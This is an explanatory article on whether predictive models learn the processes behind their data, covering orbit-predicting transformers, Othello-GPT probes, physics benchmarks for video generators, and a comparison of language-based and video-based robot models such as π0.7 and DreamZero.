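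Someone who suspects an inverse-square law needs only one of the ten numbers to predict the force elsewhere on the orbit. In the paper's printed prompt, the force is 0.0000291 at (−26.06, −7.01), where the squared distance is 728.3. Their product, 0.0212, should be the same everywhere on the orbit. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the force should be 0.0212 / 656.5 ≈ 0.0000323. The models had no limit on how long they could reason, but most of their predictions were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in their training text, but that did not ensure that they applied it to unlabelled numbers. The test covered only five solar systems, though, and today's models might well pass it.

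*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the transformer's failure to its tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval a token with a random starting vector. Neighbouring positions therefore started out as unrelated as distant ones, and the model never learned the accurate map of space it needed to work out the distance r.

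Liu and colleagues used plain numbers for the coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, so that the model would learn to cope with its own small errors. They also varied how many past positions it could see. Newton's law needs only two:

r_{t+1} ≈ 2r_t − r_{t−1} + a(r_t) · Δt²

Here r_t is the planet's position, a(r_t) is the acceleration due to the sun's gravity at that position, and Δt is the time between observations. Without the gravity term, the same rule describes a ball moving at constant speed. Liu and colleagues then measured how accurately they could read the force and the shape of the ellipse from the network's internal values.

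| Past positions visible | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | more accurate |

The same kind of network can learn something closer to Newton's force law or to Kepler's ellipses, depending on how much of the past it sees. The network that learned ellipses also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise. Training for low error alone would therefore favour the ellipse over the force law. This fits the compression argument that training does little to push a predictor towards a rule that saves few bits. However, Liu and colleagues used a simpler set-up in which every sun has the same mass. Being able to read the force from a network also doesn't prove that the network would use it in a new task, which is what Vafa's probe tests.

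### A board inside a model of moves

Studies using the board game Othello support the opposite conclusion, that a predictor can reconstruct the process behind its data. A player may place a disc only where it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs across the board, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show which moves are legal now.

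*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small language model trained to predict the next move from lists of moves in Othello games. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules, but almost all the moves it predicted were legal.

1. Researchers fed games to the trained model and recorded its internal values after each move.
2. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from those values whether each square was empty or which colour of disc was on it. The probe could reconstruct the board.
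3. They changed the internal values to represent a slightly different board. The model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

The last step matters most, because a probe could find information that the model never uses. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the finding with an analogy. Something keeps calling out legal moves in a board game, and you then find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the board. To be sure that the calls depend on the seeds, you would have to move a seed and check whether the calls change.

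*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found a simpler code, in which the model represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Adding a suitable list of numbers to the model's internal values changes its moves predictably. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the board can be read even from a single-layer model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy.

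Vafa and colleagues also applied their probe to Othello, where models trained on moves did poorly. When they trained such models to output the whole board, the predicted boards often contained mistakes but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. They conclude that the models often recover only "enough of" the board to predict legal moves.

Their results on other tasks are more favourable. They trained transformers to say which colour had more discs on the board. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. Learning to predict moves first had not raised scores on the probe. The difference may be due to the probe's invented examples, which assign a 0 or a 1 to each board at random. Tracking individual discs helps a model count colours but gives it no advantage in learning random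 labels.

The two lines of research are therefore compatible. Othello-GPT has to track most of the board because the legal moves depend on it, whereas a model can predict orbits very well without computing forces. A predictor tends to learn as much of the underlying process as its predictions require, which may not be enough for another task.

### Where current video models fail

Veo 3, Google's video generator, can solve some simple mazes but does much worse on longer problems. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 12 kinds of problem, including geometry, counting and physics, with six videos per case. The test set is called MME-CoF, after "chain of frames", the idea that a video model can work through a problem frame by frame as a language model does in words. Veo 3 was fairly good at short paths, small rotations and reflections.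 It failed on mazes with many branches, folded shapes so that they passed through themselves, let gears turn without meshing, and generated a new cucumber when asked to handle an existing one.

In *MentisOculi*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) measured how performance depends on the number of steps. One of their tasks is Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player moves other cars out of a red car's way. The puzzles needed one to five moves. They placed the cars at odd angles and off any grid to make the scene hard to describe in words. The video models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 never did better than random moves, even though the scoring overlooked minor flaws in the videos. Five doctoral students, two of whom co-wrote the paper, solved more than 60% of the hardest puzzles. A Veo 3.1 video cost $3.20, more than 60,000 times as much as a written answer from Gemini 2.5.

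Physics tests from the second half of 2026 include newer generators. The difficulty is that a video doesn't show how heavy things are or how many metres a pixel represents. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid this by putting two objects in each scene and checking a relation between them. For example, two blocks of different mass should slide down identical ramps in the same time. If a and b are quantities that should be equal, the score is

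S = 1 − |a − b| / (|a| + |b|)

If the blocks take 20 and 30 frames, the score is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. A score of 0.4 means that one quantity is four times the other.

| Model | Friction | Gravity | Pendulum | Momentum | Average of all eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2, 14 billion weights | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Omni | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
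| Wan 2.2, 5 billion | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Cosmos 2.5, 14 billion | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Cosmos 2.5, 2 billion | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

All six models score about 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality, so realistic pictures are little evidence of correct physics. With larger networks, the average consistency score doubled for Wan and rose by a third for Cosmos, although some individual scores fell. These figures conflict with Thozhiyoor and colleagues' own statement that larger networks are not more consistent. The momentum scores measure how often two distances come out in the right order, which should happen about half the time by chance. Scores near zero are therefore odd, and probably mean that many videos didn't show a usable collision.

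*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) covers more of physics, including optics, melting and magnetism. One of its 40 tasks is a ball thrown at 45 degrees. The ball should rise to a height of v²/4g and land at a distance of v²/g, where v is its initial speed and g the strength of gravity, so the height should be a quarter of the distance whatever v and g are. Each video can earn up to 15 points for consistency, such as objects not vanishing, and up to 85 for physics, which it gets only if it is consistent enough to measure. The best of eight models, which included Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax-H3, averaged 57.76 out of 100. At most 15 of those points are for consistency, so it earned at least half of the physics points, though it was still far from reliable.

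Rankings of video models depend on what researchers measure. In *RigidBench* (2026), the two versions of Seedance 2.0 had the smallest errors in the paths of moving objects, but their images were the least similar to the reference videos.

Text prompts also make it harder to tell what a video model has learned. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when a generated apple falls, the model may have predicted the fall or may just have followed a prompt that mentioned it. This is less of a problem for tests that measure how fast the apple falls, because prompts rarely give a speed.

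### Do written steps help?

Other predictors besides video models also fail to generalise beyond familiar cases. The transformer that predicted orbits did, and Kang and colleagues cite a study in which language models did addition by recalling similar sums. But language models can get around this by writing down a rule and applying it. Once a model has written x_{t+1} = 2x_t − x_{t−1}, it can apply the formula to a speed that appears in none of its training examples, because each step is familiar arithmetic.

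A video model has no obvious equivalent to written steps. A frame can show two blocks reaching the bottom of their ramps together, but it can't express the rule that blocks of any mass will do so. The comparison between frames and written steps is also loose, because many video generators don't produce frames one at a time.

The most direct comparison comes from Rush Hour puzzles, which Zeller and colleagues wrote out as text, giving the position, size and direction of every car. People find this version exhausting, but Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well on it as people did on the pictures. When the same models received the pictures, they scored at chance or below on the hardest puzzles. Reasoning for longer did not help, even though GPT-5.1 used 13 times as many tokens. Models that can generate images while they reason scored higher when the researchers gave them correct pictures of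 the intermediate steps, but they clearly beat their text-only counterparts only on a task about fitting shapes together.

Written steps therefore help once the scene is in symbols. The researchers had put it into symbols for the text version, but these models were poor at doing so from a picture. Language models that accept video also have trouble recognising bad physics. In *Principia*, Gemini 3 Flash, the best of four, correctly judged whether a video obeyed the relevant law 66% of the time. The others scored between 50% and 55%, and guessing would score about 50%.

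One remedy is to combine the two kinds of model. *VideoCoCo* (2026) describes a system that writes a program for the 3D software Blender to render a rough video of the scene, then uses a video model to make it look realistic. The motion comes from explicit code, so it doesn't depend on whether the video model has seen a similar case. The system can choose any masses and starting positions for an invented scene, but a robot in a real kitchen would have to estimate them from camera and sensor data. If it estimated a mass wrongly, its prediction would be wrong even if it applied the correct physical law.

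## Robots in unseen places: language models against video models as the starting point

A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has to work out what someone wants and then move its arms to achieve it. *OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that videos of the changing world are abundant, whereas recordings that include a robot's commands are scarce. Developers therefore usually start with a network already trained on other data. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts as a language model that also accepts images, while a world action model (WAM) usually starts as a video generator. VLAs should cope better with unfamiliar situations if training on text is the better source of general inference, but WAMs should cope better if robots mostly lack knowledge of how things move.

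### From a camera image to a movement

Physical Intelligence's VLA π0.7, released in April 2026, turns images into movements in four steps (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*).

1. Up to four cameras photograph the scene, and sensors report the angle of each joint.
2. A vision-language network processes the pictures together with the written instruction.
3. A smaller network, the action part, uses the first network's internal values to output the next 50 movements. On a robot that takes 50 commands a second, they last one second.
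4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of these movements, and the model computes the next 50 from new pictures.

In training, the model learns to give high probability to the movements in its recordings:

p(movements | recent images, joint positions, instruction)

The vision-language network also learns to predict the movements as tokens, using next-token prediction with the same cross-entropy loss that language models use for words.

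The action part works with continuous numbers, so it can't list a probability for every option. It uses a method called flow matching instead. Training takes a recorded movement a_1 and a random value a_0, and blends them in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

a_t = t · a_1 + (1 − t) · a_0

The network receives the blend and learns to predict the difference a_1 − a_0. Suppose a joint turned by 8 degrees and the random value is −2, so the difference is 10. When the robot acts, the network starts from a random value and adds a fifth of the predicted difference at each of five steps. If it predicts 10 every time, the value goes from −2 through 0, 2, 4 and 6 to 8. The random start is useful when there are several good movements. If half the recordings pass a glass on the left and half on the right, a network that output the average would knock the glass over. With flow matching, the robot can pass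 on either side, depending on the random start.

DreamZero is a world action model (WAM) with 14 billion weights that NVIDIA released in February 2026. It uses flow matching to generate video and movements together (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*).

1. A video generator receives the recent camera frames, the joint positions and the instruction.
2. Starting from random noise, it refines the next 1.6 seconds of video and the 48 movements that go with them.
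3. The robot carries out the movements.
4. Real camera frames replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, so mistakes in the predicted video don't build up.

The chain rule splits the model's task into two factors:

p(video, movements | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) × p(movements | past, video)

The first factor is the probability of a particular future if the robot follows the instruction. The second is the probability of the movements that would produce that future, which roboticists call inverse dynamics. If the gripper is 10 centimetres from a cup in one frame and 7 in the next, it must have moved 3 centimetres towards the cup, whatever the instruction was. The exact chain rule keeps the instruction in the second factor too. Leaving it out assumes the video already shows everything the instruction could add about the movement, which is doubtful for things a camera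 can't see, such as how hard to grip an egg.

Only the second factor needs recordings of a robot's commands, while the first can be trained on any video of things moving, including videos of people. A VLA has no comparable source. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an argument that a VLA learns language and what objects are from image and text data, but learns physics only from robot movements.

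### π0.7 and its detailed prompts

π0.7 has about five billion weights. Four billion belong to a vision-language network that started as Gemma3, an open Google model, and 860 million to the action part. Its training data include demonstrations on many kinds of robot, videos of people doing tasks, and robots' own attempts, good and bad.

Mixing good and bad recordings is risky, because a model that imitates all of them ends up with mediocre movements. Developers often discard the worse ones. Ai and colleagues kept them and described each recording in the prompt. A prompt can contain:

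- the task and the current subtask, such as "clean the kitchen" and "open the fridge door"
- the length of the recording, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot is making a mistake
- goal images, which show what the cameras should see a little later

When the robot works, the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a speed that only the fastest 15% of recordings reach. This resembles the "Advantage: positive" label in π\*0.6, whose practice attempts are part of π0.7's training data. To test the labels, the researchers trained laundry-folding models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the recordings, with and without labels. The models with labels kept improving as worse recordings were added, while those without labels could get worse with more data.

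The goal images come from a separate image generator with 14 billion weights, pretrained on images and video from the web. It receives the current camera images and the subtask, and produces new goal images every four seconds or whenever the subtask changes. Ai and colleagues note that predicting movements then becomes inverse dynamics, as in a WAM. The model learned much faster with goal images, so they included them in only a quarter of the training examples to make sure it also learned to work without them.

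π0.7 was tested in four kitchens and two bedrooms that do not appear in the training data. Each of the 14 scenarios consisted of three to six instructions, such as tidying things away, opening furniture or cleaning up a spill. π0.7 followed far more of the instructions than its predecessors π0.5 and π0.6. It also did better with unusual wording, such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup". A language model has already learned what people eat soup with, so no robot recording has to contain the phrase. Goal images improved these results further.

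In one test, a robot running π0.7 had to put food back in the fridge, whereas its training recordings showed robots moving food from the fridge to the microwave. Goal images were critical to success, even though the model also received the instruction in words. The image generator was apparently better at depicting the reversed task than the rest of the model was at carrying it out from words alone.

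### An air fryer, a bagel and a shirt

None of the company's own recordings showed a robot practising with an air fryer. π0.7 failed when it was simply asked to cook a sweet potato in one, because the task has several stages and can take up to five minutes. It did much better when a person coached it one step at a time, with instructions like "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". Coaching also worked for emptying the air fryer and toasting a bagel. The earlier models followed the coaching very poorly.

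The researchers then trained a second model on the coaching sessions to give the step-by-step instructions. On five tasks, the robot did roughly as well with this model as it had with a human coach. Nobody had recorded any new movements for these tasks, but the second model had learned the order of the steps from people, so the robot was no longer working out that order for an unseen task.

Some shorter tasks worked without coaching, including pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker, spinning a desk fan and wiping headphones. Ai and colleagues say that success rates often exceed 90% on tasks in the training data and are between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot.

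The most precise test of π0.7 on a new combination of robot and task was folding a shirt. Most of the folding data came from light two-armed robots, and none came from the UR5e, an industrial arm that is longer and much heavier. π0.7 had trained on UR5e data only for other jobs. People operating the light robots often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On a pair of UR5e arms, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the longer arms better.

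For comparison, ten experienced operators steered the same arms by remote control. They had used robots for 375 hours on average but had never folded a shirt with these arms, and each had three attempts without a warm-up.

| Folding a shirt with two UR5e arms | Average progress through the task | Complete success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with goal images | 85.6% | 80% |
| Experienced human operators, first attempts | 90.9% | 80.6% |

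π0.7 was therefore about as good as skilled operators on an awkward machine, though not as good as a person folding a shirt by hand. It also needed the image generator for this result. Ai and colleagues suggest that the generator can picture how the other robot's grips would look on this one.

### New combinations or near matches?

Using an air fryer may be less new to the robot than it seems. Opening one is much like pulling out a drawer by its handle, and the robot had already picked up many objects. Videos of people and robot data from other laboratories also showed similar appliances. Ai and colleagues concede that their dataset is too large to establish which tasks are truly unseen, and that the model may mostly be "remixing" what it has learned. But they argue that remixing is the essence of compositional generalisation, and that the distinction matters little to someone who just wants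 the robot to cook a potato.

How far this ability extends depends on how the model produces it. A model that can combine opening, gripping and turning in any order should manage an appliance unlike any in its data, provided each step is familiar, but one that finds the closest recording and adjusts it should fail when that recording is too different. Kang and colleagues' small video generators often seemed to rely on the closest example in this way, although training on more combinations helped them handle new combinations.

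π0.7 compares a model retrained without the fifth of the robot data that had the most varied tasks with one retrained without a random fifth. The first did much worse on short unseen tasks. Variety therefore helps, but the result fits both explanations, because removing the most varied recordings also removes many possible near matches. A more decisive test would remove every recording in which a robot or person pulls something open by a handle, then check whether the model could still open the air fryer by combining gripping with pulling.

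### DreamZero

Ye and colleagues collected about 500 hours of recordings of people steering a two-armed robot, the AgiBot G1, in 22 places, including homes, supermarkets and offices. They aimed for variety, and each recording lasted 4.4 minutes on average and contained about 42 subtasks, whereas recordings for VLAs often repeat the same short task many times.

The researchers compared DreamZero with two VLAs, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6. Both had already trained on thousands of hours of data from many robots, and the researchers then trained them on the same 500 hours as DreamZero. All the tests used unseen environments and unfamiliar objects. The researchers defined a task by its motion and the type of object. Folding a black shirt after training on red ones therefore counted as a familiar task, but folding socks counted as unseen because it needs a different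 motion. The unseen tasks also included ironing, painting with a brush and untying shoelaces.

They repeated the comparison on a single-armed Franka robot, using a public dataset. For that robot, they counted a task as unseen if its verb did not appear in the dataset.

| Test | Attempts per model | DreamZero | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, familiar tasks, average progress | 80 | 62.2% | 27.4% |
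| AgiBot, unseen tasks, average progress | 80 | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka, unseen tasks, average progress | 40 | 49% | 33% |
| Franka, unseen tasks, complete success | 40 | 22.5% | 12.5% |

On the AgiBot, DreamZero made more than twice as much progress as the best VLA. VLAs that started without earlier robot training made almost no progress. The margin was smaller on the Franka, where DreamZero succeeded completely in nine of 40 attempts (22.5%), compared with five for GR00T and three for π0.5.

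Progress scores can also be misleading, because a robot gets partial credit for reaching the right object. Ye and colleagues noticed that the VLAs often reached for something and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction was. This habit makes sense because the VLAs were trained mostly on picking things up, but it doesn't complete a task like untying a shoelace. DreamZero's own results on unseen tasks were uneven, averaging 85.7% progress at removing a hat from a mannequin and 59.2% at shaking hands.

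NVIDIA ran the comparison itself, on data it had collected to suit DreamZero's way of learning. It had also developed one of the VLAs, so it had some reason to test that one fairly. π0.7 appeared two months later, with prompts designed to help a VLA learn from mixed data, so DreamZero's lead over π0.5 doesn't show that it would beat π0.7.

### Varied data and larger models

Ye and colleagues tested separately how much the data and model size mattered. They trained the models in these tests for less time, then had them attempt easy tasks, such as picking up fruit.

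| Model | Weights | 500 hours of data | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 14 billion | Repetitive, 70 tasks | 33% |
| DreamZero | 14 billion | Varied | 50% |
| DreamZero | 5 billion | Varied | 21% |
| VLA | 5 billion | Varied | 0% |
| VLA | 14 billion | Varied | 0% |

Varied data raised progress from 33% to 50%. The researchers explain this by the second factor of the model. The video generator can already predict plausible futures, so the robot data mainly has to teach it which movements go with which changes in the picture, and repeating one movement teaches few new pairs. The larger generator was also much better. The smaller one tended to generate things that weren't there, which led to wrong movements.

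The zeros for the VLAs are surprising because VLAs elsewhere routinely pick things up. The VLAs in this test had no earlier robot training and kept only half the layers of their original language models, as in GR00T. They often hovered near an object without touching it. This amount of varied data wasn't enough for them, and a larger network didn't help. VLAs first trained on thousands of hours of robot data did learn from the same recordings.

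Most of DreamZero's failures came from the predicted video, and the robot usually did what the video showed. As an invented example, suppose the predicted video is right 60% of the time and the robot reproduces it correctly 95% of the time. The robot then succeeds in 0.6 × 0.95 = 57% of attempts. Perfect reproduction would raise this only to 60%, whereas a video that was right 90% of the time would raise it to about 86%. Ye and colleagues conclude that better video generators should lead directly to better robots.

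*Action Images* (Zhen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is less optimistic, arguing that a model can generate a plausible future and still fail to decide how to act in an unseen environment. The paper blames the extra network that usually translates a generator's internal values into commands, because that network was trained on far less varied data than the generator. In the paper's own model, the generator itself draws the movement as three coloured blurs that mark the gripper's position and orientation from several camera angles, and simple geometry converts them into a command. Both accounts may be right for different systems, since DreamZero could learn the translation from 500 hours of varied data from one robot.

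It is also unclear whether a robot needs to generate video while it works. *AR-WAM* (2026) cites a model called Fast-WAM as evidence that predicting the future helps during training, rather than while the robot performs the task. If that holds more widely, video prediction is mainly useful for teaching the network good internal representations, and the robot could act without generating video first.

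Generating video takes a lot of computation. DreamZero at first needed 5.7 seconds to compute 1.6 seconds of movement. Ye and colleagues reduced this to 0.15 seconds, partly by using a single refinement step. With a single step, the ordinary model's progress at clearing a table fell from 83% to 52%, while a version trained to find the right movements when the video is still mostly noise reached 74%. Even so, DreamZero produces about seven sets of movements a second on two of NVIDIA's most powerful chips, whereas VLAs can produce more than 20 on consumer hardware. DreamZero's memory also covers only about the last six seconds.

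### Learning from someone else's video

A WAM can learn from recordings that contain no commands, because they still train its first factor. Ye and colleagues filmed 12 minutes of people doing nine of the unseen tasks and added the video to DreamZero's training data. Average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. Twenty minutes of video from a different robot raised it to 55.4%. The tasks were then no longer entirely new, because the training data included video of them, but the model still had to infer the AgiBot's movements.

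DreamZero also adapted to a new robot body, the YAM, with 30 minutes of recordings of 11 tasks. It still followed instructions and could handle objects absent from those recordings, such as pumpkins and teddy bears. The YAM and the original robot both have two arms with simple grippers, so this was a fairly easy change.

Several members of the team went on to found Dream Labs, which released the WAM Dream-1 in October 2026. In *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), the company says Dream-1 can control unfamiliar robots on unseen tasks in unseen environments, with no recordings from the new robot. The examples include hanging a mug on a hook and scooping cat litter. Dream Labs also shows clips of 27 unfamiliar robots in simulation and several real ones, but it chose which simulated attempts to show, so those clips don't indicate how often Dream-1 succeeds.

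Dream-1 can switch robots partly because it outputs the gripper's position rather than the arm's joint angles. An outstretched arm with two 30-centimetre segments reaches 60 centimetres, but the same joint angles would take an arm with two 40-centimetre segments to 80 centimetres. If Dream-1 instead outputs a gripper position 60 centimetres away, the longer arm's own software can bend the elbow to reach it.

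The same design causes one of Dream-1's limits, which Yicai's *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子* (2026) reports. The model does not plan the path of the whole arm, so it can fail when there are obstacles, when a joint reaches its limit, or when the new arm is built very differently. Dream-1 works only with two-armed robots that have simple grippers, and it does not cover walking, dexterous hands or whole-body control. It averaged 59% in the company's own evaluation, and each attempt cost about a sixteenth as much as one with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Yicai warns that such a score is not a success rate in real homes and factories. For cases where Dream-1 fails, the company offers to retrain it on a few demonstrations.

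### A language model in charge of ready-made skills

A language model can also direct a robot without learning to output movements. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu et al., 2026) connected GPT-6 Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid that already had skills such as walking to a place, picking up and putting down an object, and opening a drawer. Astra chooses a skill and a target, receives a report of the result, and decides what to do next.

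The researchers put the robot in an unseen kitchen, meaning one the system had no training data from, and let it explore before starting work. Astra chose where to look, then built a simulated copy of the room from the robot's camera images and laser scans, which gave it a record of things that were out of view.

In one demonstration, the robot gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away cartons of spoiled milk and juice. In another, someone said they had forgotten their medicine. The medicine was out of sight, so Astra used its stored images to find the right drawer. The robot opened the drawer, handed over the medicine and threw away a carton.

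These are two filmed tasks without success rates, and the robot used only skills it already had. But nobody had trained it to connect a forgotten medicine with a particular drawer. A robot that already has the necessary skills can therefore use a language model's general inference directly, without a VLA or WAM in between.

Other developers also let language models create part of the skill. Rao (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, describes how Argon taught a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm to use a pedal bin. Argon built a simulated bin and practised stepping on its pedal. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models control a simulated G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different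 rooms, lighting and details. This test is close to in-context learning, because anything the model learned from practice has to be in its notes or code.

### What to do and how to move

If language mainly helps a robot decide what to do, language models should do well at following instructions and badly at difficult movements. Results from a simulated contest called RoboColiseum fit this pattern, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, easily beat dedicated robot models at following instructions and understanding space. All four lost to a dedicated model called Paimon at tasks with complicated movements, such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

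In one case, a language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it so awkwardly that it couldn't lift it. When the prompt told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. Some apparent lack of skill is therefore a lack of knowledge that a sentence can supply. A record of its earlier actions also helped Astra, which put a block into a box in all four layouts with the record but in only two without it. In the two failures, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to place it.

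The weakness in movement may not last. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that by late November 2026, language models ranked first and second on a combined index of robot tests, ahead of every model designed to control robots. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress between August 2025 and August 2026, but the leading system's odds of success on them then rose 21-fold in three months. Playground attributes the faster progress to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both newer than the models in RoboColiseum. It also reports that robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

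Work by other groups does not settle whether NVIDIA's result holds more widely. Wang and colleagues, university researchers who built their own WAM, found that training it on first-person videos and robot recordings improved its results mainly in unfamiliar conditions. How well a WAM performs in a new place may therefore depend on this later training as well as on the video generator it started from.

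*Beyond Task Success* (2026) compares the two kinds of model, though only in simulation, and finds differences that success rates do not capture. *JEPA-WAM* points out that evaluations of WAMs have mostly tested whether the robot can carry out tasks and cope with physical changes. They have less often tested whether it follows the instruction when several tasks in the same scene look alike. A WAM could therefore do well on the usual tests by continuing the scene in the most plausible way, whatever the instruction was.

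The strongest evidence for starting from a language model is that it helps robots with new goals, unusual wording and new sequences of familiar steps. Starting from a video model seems to help more with new movements, such as ironing or untying a lace, but the evidence for this is mainly DreamZero's results and the developer's own comparison. In unseen places where the movements are familiar, DreamZero beat π0.5, but π0.7 has also improved on π0.5, so neither starting point has a clear advantage. Success on a new robot body depends at least as much on how the model expresses its commands, and how closely the new robot resembles the old ones, as on the starting point.

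All of these systems combine language and video. π0.7 started as a language model, but its results on folding shirts and returning food to the fridge depended on an image generator. DreamZero started as a video generator, but it receives its goals in words through a pretrained text encoder. To untie a shoelace on request, it needs language to identify the task and video to predict what doing it will look like.

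## What could replace internet text as training data for robots

People wrote the recipes, bug reports and complaints on the internet for their own reasons, and developers later used these trillions of words of purposeful behaviour to train language models. No comparable archive of movement exists. Millions of people fold laundry every day, but few film it, and a film leaves out much of what a robot would need to do the same. If Levine is right that text works as training data because people had already picked out what matters, a replacement would have to show people or robots pursuing goals in roughly the variety of situations that text describes.

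### What different recordings contain

| Source | Movements | Forces and touch | Goals | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot demonstrations | Exact commands | Only if the robot has the sensors | In the instruction | Few, because developers often discard them |
| Recorded human behaviour | Estimated from the positions of the hands | Missing unless people wear sensors | Usually in a label or caption | Some, if they survive filtering |
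| Raw video | Missing | Missing | A viewer has to guess | Plenty, but unlabelled |
| Simulation | Exact | Exact in the simulation, approximate in reality | Someone has to write them | As many as the computer has time for |

Robot demonstrations are the most complete data, since the computer stores the command that went with each camera image, but they are slow to collect. A hundred operators, each steering a robot for 2,000 hours a year, would need five years to record a million hours.

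Filming people is much faster. O'Shei (2026) reports in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that NVIDIA has published 100,000 hours of first-person video from a million-hour collection, along with head and hand positions and written annotations. A developer can use the hand positions to calculate where a robot's gripper would have to go. But O'Shei points out that video of human hands doesn't include joint torques, touch or the limits of any particular robot's motors.

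Forces matter because two movements that look the same can require very different grips. If two fingers hold a carton from the sides, friction has to support its weight:

2μN ≥ mg, so N ≥ mg / 2μ

N is the force each finger presses with, μ is the coefficient of friction, m is the carton's mass and g is 9.8 m/s². If μ is 0.5, a full one-kilogram carton needs about 10 newtons from each finger, and an empty 30-gram one needs about 0.3. A robot that learned the movement only from video could drop the full carton or crush the empty one.

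*EgoExplorer* (Zhang, 2026) describes a wearable system that records touch along with first-person video, whole-body motion, finger movements and a description of each step. Its dataset covers 100 hours, one ten-thousandth of NVIDIA's collection.

Simulation is good for practising a skill that a program can score. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a network that keeps the company's humanoid balanced and moving naturally, and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure trained it entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 environments at once. If each ran at normal speed, an hour of training would give the network about 23 years of practice. A program can easily check whether a robot has fallen over, but it is harder to write one that checks whether a living room is tidy. Somebody also has to build the simulated room and fill it with toys. So a simulator can supply practice,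 but it doesn't contain the goals and odd situations that people write about without being asked.

### Treating people as another kind of robot

In December 2025, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues at Physical Intelligence and Georgia Tech tested whether a robot model could learn from recordings of people without a special method for translating between human and robot data (*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*). They started with π0.5, a VLA already trained on many kinds of robot.

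1. People repeated each task with a camera on the head and, in some versions, one on each wrist.
2. Software reconstructed the movement of the head camera and the positions of 17 points on the hands.
3. From the palm and two fingers, the researchers calculated a position and orientation for each hand, and recorded how these changed, as they would for a robot's gripper.
4. They labelled each short step in words.
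5. They trained π0.5 on equal amounts of this data and the most similar robot data.

They left out how far each hand was open, because it is hard to estimate while someone is holding an object. The model therefore had to learn from robot data alone when to close the gripper.

| Task | What only the human recordings contained | Hours of human recordings | Robot data only | With human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
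| Tidying a spice rack | The test kitchen | 3 | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The test apartment | 3 | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 3 | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs into cartons | Sorting the eggs by colour | 5 | 57% | 78% |

The average rises from 42% to 66%, a factor of about 1.6. Kareer and colleagues say performance nearly doubled, which fits the first two tasks but not the others. Those two tasks also don't count as work in an unseen environment in the sense used here, because people had recorded data in those rooms, although the robot data came from elsewhere.

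The eggs are the most interesting case. The robot could already put eggs into cartons, but it placed them more or less at random, regardless of colour. The people's recordings gave it the new goal of placing them by colour, which it achieved with movements it had learned from robots.

Recordings of people helped more when the model had already trained on more varied robot data. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) compared starting models that had trained on none of the robot data, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it, and all of it plus data from other robots. In the egg task, extra robot data stopped helping after about 60% of the dataset if the model saw no human recordings, but kept helping if it saw them.

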